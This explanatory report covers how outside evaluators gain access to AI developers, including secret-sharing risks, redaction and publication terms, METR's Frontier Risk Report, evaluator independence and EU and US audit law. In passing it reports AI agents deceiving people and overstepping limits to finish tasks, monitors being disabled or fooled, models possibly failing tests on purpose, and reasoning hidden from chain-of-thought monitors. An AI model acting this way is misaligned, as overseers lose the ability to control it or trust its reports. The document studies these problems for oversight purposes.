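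Much of what an investigator needs has less commercial value, including most records of who saw an alarm and what they did about it. Commercial value also fades with time. If competitors are likely to discover a training method within a year, the developer has less to lose by letting an investigator examine last spring's training run than this week's. Security weaknesses, however, remain dangerous until somebody fixes them.

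### How much risk an evaluator adds

The risk added by sharing a secret with evaluators depends on how many people already know it. Suppose each person who knows it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. If 500 employees know it, the chance of a leak is 39.4%, and adding six evaluators raises it to 39.7%. If only 20 employees know it, adding six evaluators raises the chance from 2.0% to 2.6%, or to 7.7% if the evaluators' computers are easier to break into and each evaluator has a 1 in 100 chance of leaking it. The developers' argument is therefore strongest for closely held secrets that evaluators would store on their own systems.

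In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon leaked onto a public file-sharing network. The RUSI report by Hurel and colleagues cites this as an example of accidental exposure. But Meta had given the researchers copies of the model, and an evaluator who works on a company's own computers doesn't need a copy. Most of the report's other examples don't involve evaluators.

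#### METR's precautions and its two security incidents

METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. When a developer shares an unreleased model, METR gives the model an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a meeting title on the screen outside a conference room, or a bet in a prediction market. Even saying that METR doesn't have access to a model can leak information, because it helps a listener work out which models METR does have.

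These precautions did not prevent two security incidents in 2026, which METR (2026) described in August. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive information ran AI agents on a personal cloud server. The software, written largely by an AI, had a flaw that silently switched off the login. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the password for using a developer's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of computing on public models. METR was slow to notice because its tests often use large amounts of computing and because the developer provided it free, so there was no bill.

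In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally put online a search tool with a bug that could have exposed unpublished test data. The database behind the tool was supposed to contain only results from non-sensitive models, but it also held some sensitive model data. METR took the tool offline during the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent security researcher eventually reported.

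METR and its security consultants believe that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. In March, METR's internal barriers worked as intended, since the stolen key gave access only to public models. In May, sensitive data was outside the barriers that should have protected it, and METR was partly lucky. Both incidents support the developers' claim that even an evaluator that takes security seriously adds risk. But both involved systems outside the developers' control, so they are a stronger argument for keeping the most sensitive material on the developer's computers than for hiding it from evaluators.

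Evaluators' systems can also put other people at risk. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), three of the Claude break-ins that METR is reviewing began in an outside party's test environment or while one was being used.

#### The RUSI matrix

Hurel and colleagues held three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including evaluators and staff of AI companies. They used the results to rate how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access. Some of the ratings are below, with a dash where they gave none:

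| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from knowledge of the methods | Tampering with it | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | High |
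| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

Even letting someone only ask a model questions and read its answers carries a medium risk of theft, because a rival can train its own model to imitate the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. But ordinary customers can ask questions too, so a developer gains little by limiting a trusted evaluator to the access it already sells.

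The matrix is most useful for choosing the least dangerous access that still lets an evaluator answer a question. An evaluator who wants to train a lie detector on a model's activations needs to read them but not change them, so the developer can rule out tampering by giving read-only access. An evaluator who wants to find the source of an unwanted behavior needs training data, which Hurel and colleagues rate as carrying a high risk that someone could rebuild the model.

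The ratings are indicative, and they don't estimate how likely an evaluator is to leak anything. The matrix also leaves out interviews, incident reports and internal messages, which an investigation of a company's conduct needs most, so a developer can't use it to show that those are too dangerous to share.

### Whether the loss outweighs the benefit

Suppose a secret is worth $500 million to a company, and six evaluators raise the chance of a leak by 0.6 percentage points. The expected loss is $3 million. If the company expects to gain only $1 million from the audit, it has a financial reason to refuse. But if the audit also has a 1% chance of exposing a fault that would otherwise cost other people $1 billion, its expected benefit to them is $10 million. The audit is then worth doing even though the company would expect to lose money.

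These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones well. But they show how a company can conclude that an audit isn't worth the risk even when it would benefit everyone else. If commercial secrets leak, the company's loss overstates the loss to society, because competitors gain part of what the company loses. The company's loss may understate the harm to society if the weights of a dangerous model are stolen, since the thief could use the model to harm people who have nothing to do with the company. Developers therefore have a better case for withholding weights than training methods.

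Narrowing an evaluator's access reduces the chance of a leak, but it also makes the audit less useful, because the evaluator finds less. Narrow access therefore isn't necessarily the right choice, even if a leak would do more harm than the audit would do good. A developer can keep access broad and make a leak less likely in another way, if it can find one that interferes less with the investigation.

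### Model architecture as a hard case

A model's architecture includes how many layers it has and how they connect. METR puts these details in its most sensitive class of data, and Anthropic does not give METR's team access to them. Architecture can affect how far an evaluator should trust a model's chain of thought.

Most language models are transformers, which choose each token by passing numbers upward through a fixed number of layers, say 100. Each layer can also use numbers computed for earlier tokens, but only those from lower layers. A calculation that needs more than 100 consecutive steps therefore has to pass through the text, where a monitor has some chance of seeing it. The text can still be misleading, since the model can do shorter calculations without writing anything down.

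Other designs feed the numbers from the last layer back into the first without turning them into a token. Researchers at Meta described a model of this kind, called Coconut, in 2024. Such a model can do a long calculation that never appears as text, and it can pass along far more information at each step. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, while 5,000 internal numbers of 16 bits each can hold up to 80,000 bits.

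An evaluator who finds no sign of deception in a chain of thought needs to know which design produced that chain of thought. The same information could help a competitor, because learning that a leading developer had made the second design work at scale could by itself save a rival months of failed experiments. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that this kind of overlap between crucial intellectual property and information about risk can lead to arguments.

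The evaluator only needs to know whether the model can do long calculations without writing text, and roughly how long they can be. The developer could answer that in writing, without revealing the whole architecture, and let one evaluator check the relevant code at the developer's office. An evaluator who can't see the code could give the model problems with more and more consecutive steps and no known shortcut, and not let it write anything before its answer. If the model solves problems of 1,000 steps, it is probably doing long calculations without writing them down. Failure would be weaker evidence that it can't, because a model that recognises the test might fail on purpose.

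### Safer ways to share information, and what they cost

Evaluators who work at the developer's office don't need copies of anything. Tlaie and Farrell called this the preferred arrangement in March 2025 but thought it unfeasible at the time. METR and Redwood Research have since worked this way at OpenAI. The arrangement protects the developer well against hackers who target the evaluator, but evaluators may not be able to use their own software, and they lose access to the evidence when they leave. If somebody later doubts a finding, nobody outside the company can check it unless the company lets evaluators back in.

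In a secure remote environment, the evaluator connects from elsewhere to the developer's computers and can read files but not download them. Hurel and colleagues also suggest secure enclaves, areas of a computer chip that shield data from the rest of the machine. A remote environment saves travel and makes longer investigations easier, but someone who steals the evaluator's login may be able to read the same files. The developer may also want to check every chart and table before it leaves the system, which would slow the work and show the company what the evaluator is finding.

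Compartments limit each evaluator to the information needed for one task. One person might read training transcripts while another examines the monitoring system, so neither could leak everything. But neither could connect a failure of the monitor to a training run that began the same day. A senior evaluator with access to both compartments could, but would be a more attractive target for hackers.

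Reuters reported that developers were considering having employees watch embedded evaluators as they work. An observer can stop an evaluator from photographing a screen but also learns what the evaluator suspects, as an observer in an interview would. Automatic logs of the evaluator's activity reveal this too if the company reads them every day. The two sides could instead agree to have an independent party keep the logs and open them only after a suspected leak.

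Reuters reports that another measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Even an honest evaluator might unintentionally use what they saw at the first company when advising the second. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, says that information an employee has memorised may be a trade secret. But the preamble to the EU directive excludes from trade secrets the experience and skills that employees gain in their normal work, which can be hard to separate from memorised information.

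Such a bar leaves fewer people able to compare companies. An evaluator who has seen two monitoring systems may notice that one lacks a check the other has, which someone who has seen only one may miss. If the bar applies only to individuals, METR can still send separate teams to two developers, but nobody at METR can make the comparison if each team also has to keep its findings from the other.

### Answers without the raw data

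A developer can also let outsiders ask questions about its data but give them only totals in response. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 without being able to read any of them.

The researchers wrote questions such as "What type of guidance is this person asking for?" Claude answered them for every conversation, and a program called Anthropic Insights grouped similar answers. The researchers received a description of each group and the number of conversations in it. The program dropped groups that were too small, because they might have identified someone. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people break its rules, but the researchers could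 publish findings inconvenient for the company.

The privacy protection seems to have worked. Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results, and they could not identify any. The Stanford group also found that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks (work that affects other people or is hard to undo), which earlier research had not suggested.

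The pilot took a lot of Anthropic's staff time and was slow, with partnerships beginning in February and Anthropic publishing the results in August. A badly worded question could put conversations in misleading groups, and nobody could read the conversations to check. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, but people use Claude differently, and some questions that worked on WildChat failed on the real data. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected this kind of error.

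The method is weakest on questions about misbehaviour, which are the most important ones for an auditor. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Claude tends to find a problem in every conversation if the question assumes one exists, and may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic had tested the tool's accuracy on conversation topics, but not on judgements of the model's behaviour. Anthropic strongly advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is. A separate classifier with fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable", would give better figures.

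The data also had gaps. It excluded business customers and anyone who used Claude through the API. Anthropic withheld groups that described how users had got around its safeguards, which covered about 3% of the conversations in METR's study. That is a sensible precaution against copycats, but someone auditing the safeguards would need those groups. Totals are useful for studying common behaviour, but if Claude had done something seriously wrong in five conversations out of 250,000, the program might have dropped them as too few. Someone investigating such an incident has to read the transcripts.

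### Source code in court and chemical weapons inspections

US courts often have to let one company's experts read another company's source code, for example in a patent case. The federal court for Northern California, which covers Silicon Valley, has a model protective order for such cases. The owner puts the code on a computer without internet access in a secure room. The other side's lawyers and outside experts can read it there but not copy it, though they can request printouts of the limited parts they need for court documents. The owner can object to an expert in advance. People who have seen the most sensitive technical material may not help obtain patents in the same field until two years after the case ends.

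European law has a similar aim. The EU directive's preamble says that owners of secrets often don't sue because they fear losing the secret in court, so courts should protect it during the case and afterwards.

If companies can show their code to an opponent's experts in a lawsuit, they can probably show parts of a model's architecture to an evaluator. But disclosure works in court because a judge can punish a leak and overrule an owner who claims that a file is irrelevant. A developer that invites an evaluator decides for itself what is relevant. A patent case also addresses a fairly narrow question, so it is easier to tell which files matter than in an open-ended investigation.

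The same problem arises at chemical plants and military sites inspected under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. A country that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. The inspected country may then use "managed access" to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings instead of visiting all of them, and limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the treaty's lists.

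An AI developer could use most of these methods. It could let evaluators pick 50 training runs at random from a complete list, or run a program that reports only whether a transcript contains certain kinds of misbehaviour. Such a program can miss new kinds of misbehaviour, just as an analysis limited to the treaty's listed chemicals would have missed many of the Novichok nerve agents before countries added them in 2019.

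Managed access is also less well tested than court orders, because no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. But the convention requires a country that gives inspectors less than full access to make every reasonable effort to settle their concern in another way. Voluntary audits of AI developers generally lack such a rule. Under one, a developer that withheld its architecture from evaluators would have to help them test how much the model can calculate without writing anything down.

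## Redaction and the right to publish

An evaluator who finds out how much a model can calculate without writing anything down may still not be free to publish the answer. An agreement with a developer has to settle both what the evaluator can see and what the evaluator can make public. A developer can grant broad access and still tightly restrict what the evaluator publishes.

Four companies gave METR information about the architecture of their most capable models for its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR could then tell the public that none of these models can do long chains of consecutive reasoning without its chain of thought, and it didn't have to describe the designs.

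If evaluators can't disclose what they learn, the developer can still fix the faults they find. But nobody outside can check that it did, or distinguish an undisclosed bad result from a test that was never run.

### Five kinds of publication terms

Suppose an evaluator stages 20 attacks on a developer's monitoring system, and the monitor misses 14 because it reads only the beginning of each transcript. The number embarrasses the developer. The reason would help an attacker until the developer fixes the monitor. What the public learns depends on the evaluator's terms, listed here from the weakest right to publish to the strongest:

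| Terms | What the developer can do | What the public may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the whole text | Block any sentence, or the entire report | Possibly nothing, not even that the test took place |
| Consent for confidential facts | Refuse to release facts that are not public | That the evaluator considers the monitor weak, without the number or the reason |
| Redaction of listed categories | Remove only agreed kinds of information, such as security weaknesses | That the monitor missed 14 of 20 attacks |
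| Redaction that the evaluator may publicly dispute | The same, but the evaluator can object in public | The same, and whether the evaluator thinks the developer cut too much |
| No control | Nothing, except under the general law | The number and the reason |

The order depends on how each agreement defines its terms. If "non-public information" is one of the listed categories, the developer can remove almost anything the evaluator learned inside the company, as OpenAI could in the Hugging Face investigation. Reuters saw a contract of the second kind, which bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly ask this of the firms they work with. But if the contract counts every result from an unreleased model as confidential, the company can block nearly as much as it could if the whole text needed its approval.

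Developers have little control over what evaluators publish about models that anyone can use, such as the DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR tested. But evaluators also have the least right to inside information about these models.

#### How OpenAI has used its power of approval

METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR explained in a footnote that the two organizations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. It said the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI would still have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

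The known cuts to METR's other work for OpenAI were small. The cuts to its GPT-5 report, as listed by METR's Lucas Sato, were details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. In its review of the gpt-oss experiments, METR (2025) made one material edit, which didn't affect its conclusions. It removed a comparison between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version, which showed how the company had followed up on a recommendation for clearer risk thresholds. OpenAI asked for the removal because it considers such drafts confidential.

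These cases suggest that OpenAI has used its power lightly, but they are weak evidence of what it would do with a seriously damaging report, since it could block its publication.

#### What a cut can do to a result

A redaction can make a published number hard to interpret. In its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED asks evaluators to explain what they measured, how they did it and why the method suits the purpose. If the developer in the example lets the evaluator publish "14 of 20" but removes the description of the attacks, readers can't tell whether the monitor missed crude attacks, which would be much worse, or only very elaborate ones.

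Anthropic's terms for METR are meant to limit such cuts. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic can redact only narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance. If Anthropic removed the description of the attacks, METR could write that the missing passage affects how readers should understand the result and falls outside the agreed categories. Readers would still not know what the passage contained, but Anthropic would have to defend the cut in public.

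Clubic also reports that the METR team works separately from the rest of the organisation, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves few people at METR who can judge whether a redaction was fair.

### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

METR published the report on 19 May 2026. It assesses the risk of what METR calls a rogue deployment, a set of AI agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It covers agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March.

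Each of the four companies gave METR access to its internal models and non-public information, including how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report on each company, and that company then decided which non-public facts from it could appear in the public report on all four.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, in which some companies had to approve its reports. Once a company had released a fact, METR could use it in an argument that the company disliked. For example, a company might release the fact that its monitor checks 90% of agents' runs to reassure readers, and METR could point out that the other 10% leave plenty of room for a rogue deployment.

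METR organised its evidence by means, motive and opportunity. On means, it found that agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. On motive, it found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. However, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. On opportunity, it found that the companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

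The companies' control over which facts could be published evidently did not prevent METR from criticizing them. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. It also reported that its researcher inside Anthropic had disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort, though monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempts almost immediately.

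### The limits METR acknowledged

METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't rule out that another joined and left. Such departures could make a report on the industry too favourable. If six companies joined and the two with the worst private reports quit, the public report would cover only the other four, and readers wouldn't know that two had left.

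A company can benefit from the option to leave without using it. If METR and the company disagree about releasing a fact, both know that METR could lose the company's entire contribution, so METR has a reason to give way on small points.

The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR marked a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. METR says the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not mark those redactions. The published case is therefore somewhat weaker than the one METR could have made.

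METR also restrained itself. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. Most careful writers would do the same, but METR mentions no similar rule for flattering claims. If it applied the rule only to criticism, the report would lean slightly in the companies' favour even if every sentence were true.

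METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers can learn that monitors varied in quality but can't easily tell which company had the worst one, so that company has less reason to improve it. But a company that expected to come last might not have taken part. METR stands by its conclusions, but thinks future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose, both to the assessor and to the public.

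### What a redaction summary statement covers

In a redaction summary statement near the top of the report, METR writes that, except where the report notes otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". If a company had removed something important, METR could have qualified the statement, much as a financial auditor qualifies an opinion.

METR's statement is useful because METR has seen both the full and the redacted versions. It lets readers know that METR considers its conclusions sound with the missing material included, when they might otherwise suspect that the missing passages contradict the published ones. METR also risks its reputation if that material comes out and contradicts the statement.

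Readers still don't know which companies removed material or how much they removed. The statement also covers only METR's conclusions, and readers may have other questions. Suppose a company removed an account of an agent mistakenly deleting a customer's files. METR could correctly judge this unimportant to the risk of a rogue deployment, but the company's other customers would probably want to know about it.

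A redaction summary statement can't cover information that the companies never gave METR, or claims that METR chose not to make. Readers also can't check the statement themselves. A second evaluator with access to the private reports could check it by reading what the companies removed and independently judging its importance.

### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that both companies had privately been asking for significant control over publication. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators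 had moved on.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publication decisions, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

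These replies only partly contradict Reuters' sources. Anthropic objected to the description of "all" its discussions but confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers. OpenAI could give up approval of the full text and still control much of it through its definition of confidential information. But the sources were anonymous, and Reuters did not report which side they were on. An evaluator still negotiating would have reason to make the companies' demands sound harsh.

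METR published its own proposal on 14 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR asked for timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings. It put newer evaluators such as SecureBio in a lower tier, where they need approval to publish. The final terms match what Anthropic had told Reuters and are far better for METR than strict editorial control, so either Anthropic gave way within about ten days or it had never demanded such control from METR.

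Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio generally publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also publishes corrections if it finds mistakes or changes its mind. Its terms at Anthropic could prevent it from doing either, because an evaluator that needs approval to publish can't do so if the developer refuses.

#### The open letter

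In September, evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, the signatories want evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation.

Anthropic's terms for METR come fairly close to meeting the first two conditions. Retaliation is harder to rule out, because a developer can punish an evaluator without breaking any agreement. If it doesn't renew a contract after a critical report, it can say it wanted someone with different expertise, and an outsider would have trouble proving otherwise.

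The letter is not binding. The White House accord that six companies signed later that month commits them to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but Reuters notes that it doesn't specify how the reviews should work.

### Whether evaluators soften their findings

An evaluator can test unreleased models only if developers give it access. If it publishes a harsh report, the developer can choose someone else for its next model. The evaluator therefore has a reason to soften its findings, even if it takes no money and nobody threatens it. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

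A long report involves dozens of close decisions, such as whether to call a weakness "significant" or argue over a redaction. If an honest evaluator resolves 50 of these slightly in the developer's favour, the whole report will be too mild, although each decision looks reasonable on its own.

#### Evidence from other kinds of auditing

An article in Tech Policy Press concludes that financial dependence undermines oversight. It cites the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 and brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen. People remember Enron because the audit failed, so the example can't show how often dependent auditors fail.

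An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For two years, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues instead had some plants audited by randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and knew that others would repeat some of their measurements. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

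The experiment changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work all at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. METR has adopted something like the second change, because its money doesn't come from the developers. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, and outsiders can rarely repeat a measurement that depends on internal records.

#### Evidence from METR's own work

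METR has given the most direct evidence that dependence affects AI evaluators. It acknowledged that its relationships with companies influenced both the option of silent exit and smaller judgements in the *Frontier Risk Report*. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack acknowledged a similar influence on their drafting and redactions. These admissions are credible because they could damage the evaluators' reputations, but they don't show how much milder the reports became.

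METR has also published criticism and kept its access. In May 2026 it wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and in October Anthropic gave METR the broadest access of any evaluator. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than three months after the Hugging Face report, though with a narrower scope than METR had proposed. These cases suggest that moderate criticism doesn't automatically end a relationship. But METR is the best-known evaluator in a field with few alternatives, and a smaller group might not get the same treatment. Groups that lost access after criticising a developer, or never got it, are also less likely to have published reports to count.

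METR has said of several reports that a developer's review did not change their conclusions. This is good evidence about the effect of the review, but poor evidence about whether evaluators soften their reports, because an evaluator worried about future access can soften a sentence before the developer sees it.

#### What evaluators can do about it

METR refuses payment, which removes one way a developer could influence it. But it still accepts free computing, which was worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation alone.

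An evaluator that refuses money can still have personal ties to developers. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticised its links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Such ties are a reason to want more than one evaluator, with staff from different backgrounds. They don't show that any finding is wrong, and few people who have never worked for a developer know how to investigate one.

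Publishing the terms of access lets readers decide how much to trust a report. A reader who knows that OpenAI could have blocked METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol will give less weight to the post's lack of serious criticism. But the reader can't calculate how much less weight to give it, and someone who sees only the headline result won't make any adjustment.

Evaluators can also show how their judgement changed after the developer responded. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's section on automated research. The original covered the report as METR had received it, and the other took account of changes Anthropic planned to make. Each had an appendix on the differences, and METR recommended the original. Readers can compare the two and judge whether METR became milder for good reasons. Stating a disagreement about a redaction similarly helps readers judge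 it, but the evaluator must be willing to annoy the developer.

A reader commented under METR's post on the *Frontier Risk Report* that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This may have become less true since September 2026, when the six companies promised to use outside evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) still describes the balance of power as lopsided, because there are no uniform rules. A company can keep its promise by using any evaluator that accepts its terms.

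Tech Policy Press proposes that developers pay jointly into an AI Assessment Fund, because donations are unpredictable and too small. No evaluator would then depend on one company's money, but a developer could still turn away an evaluator it disliked unless someone else assigned evaluators to developers.

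## Legal powers to demand access

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and three outsiders could investigate the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI agreed. A law can make evaluators less dependent on developers' consent by requiring a developer to hire an auditor and show that auditor whatever the audit needs, or by letting a public authority demand access.

If a developer refuses to share the transcripts of a training run, an evaluator it invited can report the refusal or leave. An auditor conducting a legally required audit can't seize the transcripts, but the developer may be breaking the law by withholding them. An authority with compulsory powers can order the developer to hand them over and fine it if it doesn't.

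The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, compulsory powers to evaluate general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. In the United States, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require annual audits. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill, would require them nationwide.

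| | EU AI Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may look | The Commission, or experts it appoints | An independent third party | A licensed verification organisation |
| At what | The model, including weights, source code and hosting computers | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems |
| For how long | No fixed length; the Commission sets a deadline for providing access | An audit every year, with no minimum length | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
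| Who chooses the auditor | The Commission | The developer | The developer, from licensed organisations |
| How it protects secrets | Confidentiality duties and checks on experts' security | Limits on notes and copies, on-site reading, redactions | Narrow security rules, and redactions that the government can review |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Up to $1 million a day |
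| Status | Enforceable since August 2026 | Signed; audits start in 2028 | In committee |

The penalties differ greatly. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the EU's maximum as 3% of turnover, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company of that size could owe $365 million if it refused access for a year. Illinois can charge at most $1 million for a first violation. It also has no separate penalty for refusing an auditor a document, so the state's attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the document did not meet the law's requirements.

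### Testing by agreement

The British and American government institutes have no legal power to demand access to the models they test. Parliament has not given the UK AI Security Institute that power, so it depends on agreements with developers. It also can't insist on more time for testing. Its test of Claude Opus 4.6 lasted three working days.

The US institute, CAISI, works the same way. In May 2026 it announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those with Anthropic and OpenAI. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She does not consider its tests independent of the industry, even when they are rigorous.

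President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept testing voluntary. It directed agencies to design a framework in which developers can give the government up to 30 days with a model before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Under the order, this framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

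The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September is also voluntary. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can sue a company for breaking the promise. The accord does not specify what the auditor may see.

### What the EU can demand

The European Commission can ask a developer for documents and other information under Article 91 of the AI Act. Article 92 allows the Commission to examine the model itself if that information is not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act. The Commission can also examine a model to investigate a systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A scientific panel that advises the Commission can prompt such an investigation by raising an alert.

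Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission can ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs, and to do anything with the model that the developer's own employees can do. It can also specify how fast the connection must be. The developer may not impose limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. This access includes everything in Charnock's highest level and is far more than METR received for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

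The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity. This keeps the developer from seeing the tests and training its next model to pass them, but it also removes a record that could help the developer trace a leak.

These powers are less useful for finding out what a company knew. The employee-level access is to the model, and neither Article 92 nor the regulation mentions interviewing staff or searching internal messages. To learn who dismissed an alarm, the Commission would have to request a written explanation or documents, and rely on the developer to find the right ones. METR has no legal powers at Anthropic, but its team there can ask an engineer directly.

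The Act may also not cover every model. It generally excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that a model it uses only internally is exempt. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model. Stan, however, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before their release.

#### Experts and secrets

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with developers, so if the Commission applied this test strictly, it would exclude many of the people with the most experience. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

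Under the confidentiality rule in Article 78 of the Act, authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The 2026 regulation binds the experts to the same article. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can make a developer justify its claims of secrecy document by document and briefly describe everything it has redacted. If the developer doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

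Neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation. An Illinois auditor will probably see less than the Commission could, but the public will be able to read at least a redacted version of the auditor's report.

#### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta declined to sign when the code came out in July 2025.

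Signatories to the code commit to having qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Under the code, they should give evaluators adequate access, which can include activations, gradients and versions with fewer safeguards, depending on the test. The code's guideline is that 20 working days is enough time for most evaluations.

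The code does not give evaluators a right of access. If a signatory refuses access, the evaluator can complain to the Commission, but only the Commission can use the powers in the Act.

#### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, although Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models that fail to respond, as described in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

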